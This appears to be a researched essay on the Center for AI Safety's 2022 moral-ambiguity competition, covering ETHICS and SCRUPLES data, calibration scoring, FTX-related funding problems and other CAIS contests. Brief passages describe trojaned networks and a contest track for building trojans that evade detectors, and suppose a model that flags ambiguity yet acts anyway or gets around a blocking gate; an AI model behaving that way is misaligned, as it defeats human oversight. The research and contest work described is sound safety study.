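# The Center for AI Safety's Moral Uncertainty Research Competition, Announced in 2022

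## Teaching models moral judgment before 2022

In 2022, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced the Moral Uncertainty Research Competition, which offered $100,000 in prizes for machine learning methods that recognize when a situation is morally ambiguous. According to the announcement, published in the fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, a system that can spot moral ambiguity is more likely to proceed cautiously or signal that a human operator should step in.

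CAIS is a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco. The Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* states the organization's mission as lowering large-scale risks from AI through safety research, building the field of safety researchers, and advocating for safety standards. Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, has a PhD from UC Berkeley, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Dan Hendrycks*. Hendrycks was first author of two papers, from 2020 and 2021, that posed the problem the competition later took up.

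### Uncertainty, ambiguity and low confidence

The competition's name is slightly misleading, because philosophers use "moral uncertainty" to mean an agent's uncertainty about which moral view is correct. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could either eat at a pleasant restaurant or buy four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about what the money could do, but she does not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

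MacAskill and colleagues represent Alice's uncertainty as a set of credences, numbers between zero and one, in rival moral theories. Under their default rule, she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This is the sum, across theories, of the strength of the reasons each theory gives for the option, weighted by her credence in that theory. The rule needs amending where theories only rank options or where their scales are not comparable. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) was among the first papers to apply this idea to machine learning, with an agent that combines several ethical theories instead of following one.

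A situation is morally ambiguous, by contrast, when informed people disagree about whether an act is wrong or have no clear view. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) includes an example from the internet forum Reddit. Someone accepted a promotion without talking to their girlfriend of two years, who wanted to leave town as soon as possible. The promotion required four to five years of training, and the person planned to stay at the same location for at least ten to fifteen years. The forum's users split over whether accepting was wrong. Each of them may have been quite certain, so a case can be ambiguous without anyone being morally uncertain about it.

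A model's low confidence is another kind of uncertainty. A moral classifier from around 2020 reads a scenario and outputs a probability that the act is wrong, and its confidence is low when that probability is near 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a small language model, BERT-base, a sentence in which the narrator, on request, makes paperclips out of atoms from human bodies. The model put the probability of clear wrongdoing at 59%, compared with 97% for a blunter sentence about turning human bodies into paperclips. In another scenario, about advising a woman to undergo sterilization "to improve the gene pool", changing her name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55% to 46%, which changed the classification from wrong to not wrong. The model was unsure because it handled the wording badly, not because people disagree about these cases.

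A model could also assign 95% probability to one verdict about the promotion, even though that case is ambiguous. A detector that relied only on low confidence to identify ambiguity would then wrongly flag the paperclip case and miss the promotion case.

### ETHICS, a dataset of clear cases

The sentence about paperclips comes from an error analysis of models trained on ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues published to measure language models' knowledge of basic moral concepts. The dataset has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Four are based on philosophical traditions or concepts: justice, deontology (duties and rules), virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Commonsense morality, the part most relevant here, asks for the judgment most people would make intuitively.

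Its scenarios are in the first person, and the model must predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done what he or she describes. About 10,000 are one or two sentences long. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote them after passing a qualification test. Each wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another, with similar wording, in which the narrator does not. Five other workers then relabeled each scenario, and the team kept it only if at least four of them agreed. The team also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment because it did not want models to classify ambiguous dilemmas.

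Another 11,000 scenarios, each one to six paragraphs long, came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The team included only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

A rule that four out of five workers must agree does not keep contested cases out very well on its own. If the public is split exactly in half over an act and five workers judge it independently, at least four of them will agree in 12 of the 32 possible outcomes, or about 38% of the time. The figure halves if the four must also match the writer's intended label. The instruction to write clear cases therefore kept out many of the contested ones, and the relabeling caught some of the rest. The vote threshold is far stricter for the long scenarios.

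"Clear" also meant clear to the workers, who were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When the team had ten workers in India relabel each short test scenario, the majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings, but did not separate these from real differences in moral opinion.

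This was deliberate. The dataset's documentation warns against using it for moral dilemmas or for scenarios on which people significantly disagree. The choice makes sense for the stated purpose, because it is hard to mark a model's answer wrong when people cannot agree on the right one.

But every training example in such data has one label, wrong or not wrong, and a classifier's training penalty shrinks as its probability moves toward that label. A prediction of one half is always penalized, so the model learns to make it only when it can't determine the label. Since one half is never the correct answer in training, the model isn't taught to flag unclear cases.

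To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 long Reddit scenarios on which the vote had split, with agreement between 40% and 60%. They checked whether a model was less certain about these than about the clear scenarios. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that the model is less sure about a randomly drawn contested scenario than about a randomly drawn clear one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results beside the same models' accuracy on commonsense morality, where guessing scores 50%.

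| Model | Accuracy, normal test | Accuracy, hard test | AUROC, contested against clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 0.69 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 0.56 |

RoBERTa-large gave the right verdict on nine in ten ordinary test scenarios, but in almost a third of random pairs it was more confident about the contested scenario than the clear one. The other two models were close to chance on this comparison. The test was also easier than real life, because the long scenarios excluded those with agreement between 60% and 95%, and the models only had to tell near-unanimity from an even split.

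To build the hard test, the team trained two small models on part of the data, tested them on the rest, and kept the examples they got most wrong. This removed examples that a model can solve from superficial cues. The two small models were compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which may be part of why the larger BERT and RoBERTa models scored so much lower on the hard test than on the normal one. GPT-3, given only a few examples in its prompt and no further training, scored 73.3% on the normal test and 66.0% on the hard test, where it did better than all three models in the table.

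These accuracy figures are now out of date. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy of up to 96% on the short commonsense scenarios, using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, with a suitable prompt and no training on the dataset. Much of the gain seems to have come with improvements in general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports a correlation of 82.2% between chat models' ETHICS scores and their general capabilities, and classes ETHICS as a test of moral knowledge rather than of how models tend to behave. A high score is evidence that a model knows what most people think about easy cases. The test doesn't include contested cases, so the score isn't evidence about those.

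### SCRUPLES and the spread of judgments

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) also used this kind of Reddit post, but kept the disagreement that ETHICS had discarded. It contains 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments from a forum whose users ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers can blame the author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. In one anecdote, the author shuts the door on a salesman before he can speak, and all seven voters blame the salesman. In others, the votes are split. The model's task is to predict the whole distribution of votes, so disagreement is part of the correct answer.

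This made it possible to distinguish uncertainty about what people think from disagreement among them, which a single probability cannot do. Suppose a model gives the verdict "the author is wrong" a probability of 0.5. Lourie and colleagues point out that this could mean a 50% chance that everyone blames the author, or a 100% chance that half of the people do.

They addressed this by changing the last layer of the network. The new layer outputs a positive number α for each verdict, where an ordinary classifier outputs a probability. Together, the α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible vote shares. The expected share for a verdict is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. With two verdicts, α values of 0.1 and 0.1 give an expected share of one half, and so do values of 50 and 50. But the small values put most of the probability on near-unanimous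 votes either way, while the large values put almost all of it close to an even split. Training uses the actual vote count for each verdict, and the change takes one line of code.

The new layer improved predictions slightly. Lourie and colleagues scored predictions by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model assigns lower probability to the votes people cast. Spreading the probability evenly over the five verdicts scores 1.609. RoBERTa scored 1.046 on the test anecdotes, and 1.030 with the new layer. They also estimated that an ideal forecaster who knows the true share of people behind each verdict would score 0.742, which is above zero because individual voters differ. The new layer therefore closed about a twentieth of the gap between RoBERTa and the ideal forecaster. A simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier on the vote shares, did equally well on the development data.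 The benefit seems to have come mostly from keeping the votes, and less from the particular mathematics used.

Lourie and colleagues concluded that the long anecdotes were hard largely because the stories were hard to follow, so most of the remaining difficulty may have had little to do with morals. The same kind of model came close to human performance on a companion set of 10,000 pairs of short actions, where the task is only to pick the less ethical of the two. The anecdotes have stayed hard for later models. Thomas and colleagues found that the best of their four, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the SCRUPLES label about 66% of the time.

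That figure deserves some caution, because the label is the verdict with the most votes, and the median anecdote has only eight. If there were just two verdicts and the public were evenly divided, eight voters would still split six to two or more lopsidedly about 29% of the time. Annotator disagreement, the spread of labels that different people give the same scenario, is thus a noisy measure of ambiguity when few people vote. Voters may also disagree because the story leaves out a fact or because some of them skimmed it. The voters are also all users of one Reddit forum, and Lourie and colleagues warn that its norms may be inappropriate for another community.

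### Why safety researchers wanted models to express doubt

The case for paying $100,000 for a detector of moral ambiguity comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), rather than from either dataset alone. The agenda divides safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, and two of these areas are relevant to the competition.

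In its discussion of monitoring, the agenda focuses on the human supervisor, who has to know when to trust a system and when to override it. A supervisor who cannot tell may defer too much and give up control. Uncertainty estimation methods could help by making a model report how likely its answer is to be wrong. These reports are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Models of the time were often overconfident. The agenda identifies calibration on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge, and contested scenarios are unlike the training data for a model trained on ETHICS.

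The agenda's alignment section lists possible projects for teaching models human values, including modeling wellbeing and teaching models the law. One sentence in the list, citing the ETHICS paper, proposes models that can detect whether scenarios are "clear-cut or highly morally contentious". It suggests no method, and the best published result on the ETHICS version of the task was still RoBERTa-large's 0.69.

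## The task and prize announced in 2022

Dan Hendrycks posted the fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter on September 26, 2022, according to the index of forum posts under the essay *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*. The issue lists prizes, and its entry on the competition is only four sentences and a link. According to the entry, the competition aimed to improve uncertainty estimation and would measure "calibrated ethical awareness". Entrants had about eight months before the first round closed on May 31, 2023, so any results would date from 2023 or later.

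The link leads to the competition's own website, but no published account of the rules, data, metric or baseline has been found. It is therefore unknown whether CAIS supplied training scenarios, how many people labeled each test scenario, where those people lived, or how well a simple method scored. The announcement is also unclear about whether the whole $100,000 was for the first round.

Some similar contests are better documented. The *Learning with Disagreements* task at SemEval (2021), a series of contests in language processing, gave entrants datasets, starter models and a practice phase that opened more than five months before the evaluation. The Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), which asks entrants to identify animals in camera-trap photographs, provides a baseline model and a program for scoring entries locally. Outsiders can use such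 materials to work out what a good score means, but for the CAIS competition they have to piece this together from the announcement and earlier research.

"Calibrated ethical awareness" was not a standard measure. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) still described the calibration of language models in morally ambiguous scenarios as unstudied. The phrase could mean at least two things. A model might output the probability that a scenario is ambiguous, and be calibrated if about 70% of the scenarios it scores at 0.7 turn out to be ambiguous. Or it might output the probability that an act is wrong, and be calibrated if about 70% of people condemn the acts it scores at 0.7. In the second design, only a score near 0.5 signals ambiguity. The rest of this section assumes the first design, because the announcement argues for identifying ambiguity.

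### From detecting ambiguity to acting on it

The announcement starts from the premise that machine learning systems often make decisions that involve ethical considerations. It argues for detecting ambiguity because a system that does so will slow down or call in an operator. This reasoning works only if the caution or intervention leads to better decisions, which the announcement does not state.

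The starting point is easy to accept for some systems. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, contrast a chess program, whose choice of opening has no moral weight, with a healthcare robot that may have to put one patient ahead of another. The more a system can do in the world, the more moral decisions it will face.

Reliable identification is harder than a test on written scenarios suggests, because whoever writes a scenario has already picked out the details that matter. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes this criticism of existing tests, and uses the term "moral sensitivity" for the ability to find morally relevant features in noisy, unfiltered information. An assistant that sorts a company's email, for instance, has to notice that one message among hundreds raises a moral question before it can judge whether the question is contested.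 A detector could do very well on prepared scenarios and still miss most of the cases that matter in use.

A detector could also raise too many alarms. Suppose that 1% of decisions are ambiguous, and that the detector flags 90% of the ambiguous decisions and 10% of the clear ones. In 1,000 decisions, it will flag 9 of the 10 ambiguous ones and 99 of the 990 clear ones, so only one alarm in 12 will be genuine. An operator who keeps finding nothing wrong may start approving every decision without reading it. If the detector flagged only 1% of the clear decisions, about half of the alarms would be genuine.

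The number of false alarms worth tolerating depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a case is ambiguous, *c* the cost of having an operator review it, and *L* the average harm that a review prevents when the case is ambiguous. If reviewing a clear case prevents no harm, a review is worth its cost when *p* is greater than *c/L*. For example, if a review costs $5 and prevents an average of $100 of harm in ambiguous cases, the system should call the operator whenever *p* exceeds 5%. This rule only works if about 5% of the cases that the detector rates at 5% are in fact ambiguous, which is the practical reason to ask for calibration.

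The step from detection to caution is the weakest part of the argument, because a detector only produces a score, and something else has to turn that score into a pause or a call for help. Hendrycks and colleagues treated detection and response as separate requirements in 2020, writing that a system should detect substantial disagreement and also use it to inform what it does next. One way to connect the two is a gate, which is ordinary software that blocks an action when the score is too high. This works as long as the system has no way around the gate.

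The outcome is less certain when one model both recognizes the ambiguity and decides what to do. It might describe a case as contested and act anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded finishing the task. Measuring how well it recognizes ambiguity would not reveal this. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a test of the decision itself. A scripted history puts a language model in the role of an agent under time pressure, and the model must commit to an action or defer. The action takes a single tool call (a command to outside software), so a balanced discussion of both sides is not enough. Each scenario has two morally defensible courses of action. The test penalizes neither and assesses whether the model's choices are consistent and coherent.

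Even a system that always pauses for an operator may not reach better decisions. When a model is unsure only because it has misread a sentence, as with the paperclip scenario in ETHICS, nearly any operator can correct the mistake. In an ambiguous case, informed people disagree, so another operator might have decided the other way. The benefits of pausing are mostly that an accountable person makes the decision and can look for missing facts or ask those affected.

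"Proceeding cautiously" also requires a cautious option. An assistant drafting a letter can wait an hour for a reply with little harm, but for a system that allocates ambulances, waiting is itself a decision about who gets help. The announcement's argument is therefore strongest when delay does little harm, the action is hard to undo and an operator is available.

### How to score a detector

The following example is an illustration, not the competition's official metric. A detector gives each of five scenarios a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be ambiguous. It scores the two ambiguous scenarios 0.9 and 0.4, and the three clear ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

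AUROC compares every ambiguous scenario with every clear one, which here makes six pairs. The ambiguous scenario at 0.9 scores higher than all three clear scenarios. The one at 0.4 scores higher than those at 0.2 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.6. The ambiguous scenario scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Halving every score leaves the order the same, so AUROC is still 0.83, but calibration changes. The original scores add up to 2.2, close to the actual count of two ambiguous scenarios, while the halved scores add up to 1.1. If the operator reviews every scenario scored above 0.5, the original detector flags one ambiguous scenario and one clear one, and the halved detector flags none.

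A third detector, which gives every scenario 0.4, has the opposite fault. Its average score matches the share of scenarios that are ambiguous, two out of five, but its scores don't distinguish the ambiguous scenarios from the clear ones. The table compares the three detectors and includes their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a detector's score and the truth, which is 1 for an ambiguous scenario and 0 for a clear one, so lower is better.

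| Detector | Ambiguous scenarios | Clear scenarios | AUROC | Average score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.156 |
| Halved | 0.45, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.209 |
| Constant | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.240 |

The Brier score penalizes both the halved detector and the constant one, because it reflects calibration as well as the ability to tell ambiguous cases from clear ones. Five scenarios are too few to judge calibration in practice. An evaluator would need hundreds, grouped by score, to check whether the share of ambiguous cases in each group matches the scores.

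Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. The starter code for the Technical University of Denmark contest includes temperature scaling, which fits a single number on spare data to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. For a detector with two possible answers, this kind of adjustment doesn't change the ranking, so it can't help one that ranks clear scenarios above ambiguous ones.

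The published test on ETHICS used only AUROC, which measures ranking. Since the announced goal was *calibrated* awareness, the competition may also have scored the probabilities themselves.

### What makes a label correct

All of these scores require someone to decide beforehand which scenarios are ambiguous. The obvious method is to ask several people to judge each scenario and call it ambiguous if they split. Informed disagreement is part of what moral ambiguity means, so a split vote is fairly direct evidence of it. With this method, the organizers do not have to choose between moral theories, and other researchers can repeat the vote. Splits also vary in size, so a detector can earn more credit for distinguishing a 50–50 split from an 80–20 one.

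The method misses one kind of ambiguity. If ten people are all torn over a case but each leans slightly toward "not wrong", the vote is unanimous and the case looks clear. Also asking people how sure they are would catch this.

Careless reading causes the opposite error, a split vote over a clear case. In an online comment, Hendrycks estimated very roughly that 10% of the labels are wrong in most four-option multiple-choice language datasets built with Mechanical Turk. If each of ten annotators independently had a 10% chance of misjudging a clear scenario, at least one would dissent about 65% of the time, but at least three would dissent only about 7% of the time. Treating any dissent as ambiguity would therefore mislabel most clear scenarios, while requiring a wide split would avoid most of those errors. The requirement helps less when a confusing sentence misleads many annotators at once,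 because their mistakes are then not independent.

Better-trained annotators are another possible remedy. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) used their training as academic philosophers to relabel 100 random prompts from each of the dataset's deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics parts. In the utilitarianism part, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios, they disagreed with the crowd's label on 19% of the pairs. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context to be answered correctly.

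Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin count the 19% as a sign of poor labels, and some of those labels are probably mistakes. But a philosophy degree doesn't obviously make someone a better judge of what an ordinary person finds pleasant. Some of the 19% may be real differences of opinion, which belong in a dataset about ambiguity. The sample also leaves out commonsense morality, the part of ETHICS from which the test of contested scenarios came, so the error rates don't apply directly to that test.

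The finding about missing context seems more important for the competition. People may disagree about a scenario because each fills in a missing fact differently, and they would agree if they had it. A system should still stop in such a case, but it should ask for the missing fact, and it may not need anyone's moral judgment. Annotators could separate these cases from moral disagreements if they had an option for "not enough information", like the one SCRUPLES took from its Reddit forum.

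A narrow pool of annotators is harder to correct for, because the votes don't reveal the problem. If everyone in one country approves of an act and everyone in another condemns it, a pool drawn from either country alone will be unanimous. The scenario then goes into the dataset as clear, and a detector that correctly flags it as ambiguous loses points. Recruiting more people from the same country doesn't help. The organizers would have to recruit across communities and publish each community's votes separately. They would still have to decide which communities to include.

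LaCroix and Luccioni make the more basic objection that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a model with. Surveys show what people think, but people may be wrong. Using their answers as the standard assumes that moral facts exist and that the survey tracks them, and philosophers dispute even whether moral facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni add that moral dilemmas are especially unsuitable as test items because philosophers design them to have no right answer.

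This objection is strong against a test that marks moral verdicts as right or wrong, but much weaker against a test of whether people disagree. In the latter, a dilemma with no agreed answer can be accurately labelled "ambiguous" whether or not moral facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni nearly concede this when they say that social conventions could perhaps be benchmarked, but they insist that conventions are relative to a group and that researchers should say openly that they are measuring conventions rather than ethics. On that view, a winning entry could fairly claim to predict disagreement within a particular population, but calling this "ethical awareness" would overstate it.

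LaCroix and Luccioni also object, regardless of the nature of ethics, that no training set can cover the world's endless rare situations. Having a model abstain when its confidence is low is close to the announcement's goal, but they call this brittle because such rules fail to generalize to the variety of real situations. The best reply is that this is a reason to test detectors on unfamiliar cases. The Danish contest does so with photographs from camera locations absent from the training data. A moral version could hold back whole topics or communities from training. That would show how much performance drops on them, though not on situations that nobody thought to include.

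Even careful annotators from every community can agree and be wrong, as large majorities have been about practices that their descendants condemned. A detector trained on their votes would not flag such cases. The organizers could instead label a scenario ambiguous when the leading moral theories disagree about it, which is closer to what philosophers mean by moral uncertainty. They would then have to decide which theories to include and how much weight to give each, a choice they avoid by counting votes.

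## What became of the competition and of CAIS's other prizes

CAIS does not seem to have published any results from the competition. Searches under both of its names, the Moral Uncertainty Research Competition and the Uncertainty Estimation Research Prize, find no winners, entry count or closing notice.

CAIS's own summaries of its work don't mention the competition either. The first round was due to close in 2023. In its review of that year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) gave participation figures for another contest it had helped to host. It also described its research on MACHIAVELLI, a test with 13 measures of how ethically AI agents behave, so it was still interested in machine ethics. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building*, as archived in December 2025, lists past projects including a 2022 contest about hidden behavior in neural networks and three best-paper prizes at a computer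 vision conference that year, but not the competition.

The list is weak evidence, because it also leaves out the 2023 edition of the contest about hidden behavior, which certainly took place. The review is stronger evidence, because a $100,000 award in 2023 would have been natural to include, although the review covers only the projects CAIS considered most important.

Mazeika (2023) announced in November, in *TDC 2023 Update*, that the other 2023 contest was over, that the organizers were checking the leading entries, and that they would name the winners at a workshop on December 16. No similar message about the moral uncertainty competition has turned up. Perhaps too few good entries arrived or the contest never reached judging, but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

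### The collapse of FTX

The competition was less than seven weeks old when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's founder and some of his colleagues had financed the philanthropic Future Fund, which supported much AI safety work. The same issue of the ML Safety Newsletter that announced the competition also advertised the Future Fund's own contest, which offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's assumptions about the future of AI. Open Philanthropy (2023), another large grantmaker, later described that contest as "now-defunct" and ran a successor with $225,000 in prizes, partly in the hope that people who had already started work for the Future Fund would share it publicly.

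CAIS also offered a prize for ideas for new safety benchmarks, which was cancelled, according to a reply under its announcement. The prize was to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea, and between $100,000 and $500,000 in total, depending on the quality of the entries. Entrants could submit a brief write-up without building a dataset. Submissions were due to stay open until August 2023, and the money came from the Future Fund's regranting program. Oliver Z, who recruited staff for CAIS, gave FTX's collapse as the reason for the cancellation in a comment that seems to be about this prize. The comment doesn't mention the moral uncertainty competition.

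The Autocast competition, in which entrants built models to forecast world events, was in doubt for longer. Its announced prizes totaled $625,000, including $100,000 for a warm-up round. On December 31, 2022, forum user hrosspet (2022) asked in *Source of funding* whether any of the money came from FTX, because this would affect the risk of taking part and winning. The worry was reasonable, since the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover money it has given away. The organizers replied on January 10, 2023 that they were still waiting for a funding decision from Open Philanthropy, and that CAIS would pay for a $125,000 round itself if Open Philanthropy couldn't.

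The organizers added that Open Philanthropy might prefer to turn Autocast into a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. *The Autocast Competition* (2022), the contest's page on the competition-hosting site CodaLab, lists April 17, 2023 as the end date. That is about two months after the newsletter's deadline for the warm-up round, so the organizers seem to have extended it. CAIS's review of 2023 does not mention Autocast.

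The funder of the moral uncertainty competition is unknown. The newsletter does not name one, and CAIS had more than one source of funding at the time. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes in the 2022 contest about hidden behavior. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) describes a grant of $1,433,000, recommended by Open Philanthropy, mainly for a fellowship for philosophers but also for prizes in safety contests at NeurIPS 2022. The grant probably did not cover the moral uncertainty competition, which CAIS did not present as a NeurIPS contest and which was due to close about six months after that conference.

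One guess is that the Future Fund had promised the $100,000 and that its collapse explains the missing results. Another is that the collapse hurt the competition indirectly, since CAIS had to be ready to pay for part of Autocast.

Contest entrants do the work before they know whether anyone will pay them, so a sponsor's failure can waste months of their time. It also gives other researchers a reason to be wary of the next prize. For a contest with an eight-month first round, secure funding matters almost as much as the size of the award.

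### Who entered the contests that ran

CAIS's other contests show that machine learning researchers will enter a safety competition, at least under favorable conditions. The best documented is the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, with a prize fund of $50,000, half of what CAIS offered for detecting moral ambiguity. A trojan is hidden behavior planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the main track, entrants had to distinguish networks containing trojans from clean ones.

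Mazeika and colleagues counted 193 teams that joined, of which 70 (about 36%) submitted anything. Those 70 teams made 1,210 submissions, an average of 17 each, so most submissions were repeat attempts by the same teams.

For the 2023 edition, CAIS reported more than 125 teams and more than 3,400 submissions. If all those teams submitted entries, the number of active teams rose by nearly 80%, but if they only signed up, the number may have fallen by about a third. Interest seems to have been steady, since the most popular track had 175 registered participants on CodaLab in 2022 and 188 in 2023. Adding the tracks together could count many people more than once, because they may have registered for several.

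The advertised prize money seems to have fallen over the same period. CodaLab shows $50,000 beside each of the four 2022 tracks it lists, although that was the whole fund, and $30,000 beside each of the four in 2023. If the later figure was also a shared total, the contest kept its audience with 40% less prize money, so the money was evidently not the only attraction. The 2023 edition had added tracks on attacking large language models, a subject that had become much more popular since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

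In 2022, the winners beat the organizers' baseline methods in all five tracks. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.737 for the best baseline. At least some of this work came from outside academic safety research. The team that built the detector entered under the name of Exness, an online trading company, and the results paper lists an Exness email address for one author. A commenter on CAIS's benchmark prize had called work from outsiders one of the main attractions of prizes, but said that earlier, smaller prizes had produced little of it.

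The moral uncertainty competition may have been unable to repeat this success, even with good entrants. The trojan organizers had planted the hidden behavior themselves, so they knew which networks were tampered with, whereas the correct answers in a contest on moral ambiguity are much less certain. The trojan organizers also supplied thousands of trained networks, baseline methods and code for scoring entries locally, and their contest had a place at a major conference.

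The organizers of the trojan contest made a scoring mistake even though the contest's answers were certain. In one track, entrants tried to create trojans that would evade a set of detectors, and a lower AUROC for the detectors meant a better score. This rewarded entrants for pushing some detectors below chance, even though a reliably wrong detector is useful because anyone can reverse its verdicts. The winning entries still beat the baseline after Mazeika and colleagues accounted for this. A contest on moral ambiguity would face a similar problem if, for example, its ambiguous scenarios were longer than its clear ones, because entrants could score well by measuring length.

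CAIS returned to benchmarks in March 2024 with the SafeBench contest, this time with $250,000 from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. According to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, an issue of CAIS's general newsletter, the contest attracted nearly 100 submissions and eight won prizes. CAIS had planned three awards of $50,000 and five of $20,000, and had excluded any benchmark released before the contest opened.

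The first-prize winners included established research groups. Cybench, a test of models' hacking skills, came from two centers at Stanford, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs built AgentDojo, which measures how well AI agents work and resist attacks. They had presented it at NeurIPS 2024, more than two months before SafeBench stopped taking entries.

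A completed benchmark is worth more than a registration, but a prize for completed work may go to people who would have done it anyway. SafeBench's rule about release dates only partly solves this problem, since a team could have been well into a project when CAIS announced the contest. The prize could still have helped by drawing attention to good benchmarks or encouraging the winners to continue.

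CAIS has somewhat better evidence of this kind for its compute cluster, which gives safety researchers free computing power. By November 2023, users had produced 32 papers with it, and 70% of the labs that answered a survey said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without it. The labs had a reason to praise a free service, but the survey did at least cover what difference it had made.

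### CAIS's estimate of what its programs achieved

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimates how much additional safety research its events produced. It compares the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge with a workshop and a social event at the same conference. The workshop offered $100,000 in paper prizes, half of it for papers that discussed how their work related to catastrophic or existential risks from AI.

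The unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted research year. It equals 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability and at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). In the model, an hour of a professor's time counts ten times as much as an hour of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time counts a tenth as much. Research on trojans counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness.

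For each participant, the model multiplies seniority by ability, then by a sum over the next 60 years of research time, relevance, productivity, the probability of still working in AI, and a discount for later work. The benefit of a program is the total with the program minus the total without it.

CAIS gives a simplified example with 100 scientists and a budget of $100,000. The program gives each scientist a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Without the discount and other adjustments, the benefit is 100 × 0.01 × 60, or 60 research years for $100,000, which is 600 per $1 million.

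For the Trojan Detection Challenge, CAIS assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were already doing half of their research on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It assumed that the contest moved 2% of their research to trojans, which raised the average to about 5.15. It also assumed that engineers did not change their research after the contest, so a winning team of engineers contributes only what it does during the contest.

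The table shows the estimated research years per $1 million as CAIS added its assumptions one group at a time.

| Assumptions included | Trojan challenge | Workshop | Social event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 1,800 | 3,100 | 34,000 |
| Plus seniority | 690 | 6,500 | 77,000 |
| Plus relevance of the research | 5,500 | 47,000 | 394,000 |
| Plus productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 390 | 3,300 | 29,000 |

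Most of the workshop's advantage over the challenge comes from the seniority weights, which raise its cost-effectiveness from less than twice the challenge's to more than nine times. The challenge attracted a much larger share of engineers, and the model gives an engineer a hundredth of a professor's weight. The comparison would be very different for someone who thinks a good engineer contributes a third as much as a scientist.

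The last row is about a fourteenth of the row above it for all three programs, largely because CAIS valued research 20% less for each year of delay. At that rate, a year of research done ten years from now counts about 11% as much as one done today. CAIS argued that early work matters more because a new research field grows quickly, but acknowledged that others might prefer to wait for more advanced models to study. The discount greatly changes the totals but hardly affects the ranking.

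The social event has the highest figure mainly because it was so cheap. It cost $5,200, or about $15 per person, compared with roughly $300 per person for the challenge. That implies about 350 people and a benefit of more than 0.4 research years for each of them. These research years are weighted. One eight-hour day of a professor's research on trojans counts as 0.4 research years, because the model multiplies it by ten for seniority and by ten again for relevance.

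Even so, the estimate depends on a brief visit causing a small, lasting change in what people work on. CAIS counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than about five minutes. It had no measurements of what these people did next, and most of them may well have done nothing differently.

Spending $1 million on socials would not produce 29,000 research years, because a conference has only so many people who might come. CAIS made the same point about scale and did not conclude that it should stop offering prizes. It also compared the challenge with paying a very able scientist to work on trojans for a year, which it estimated at 170 research years per $1 million. The challenge's lead over that option is not secure, because its figure could fall to as little as 195 if it had moved 1% of entrants' research instead of 2%.

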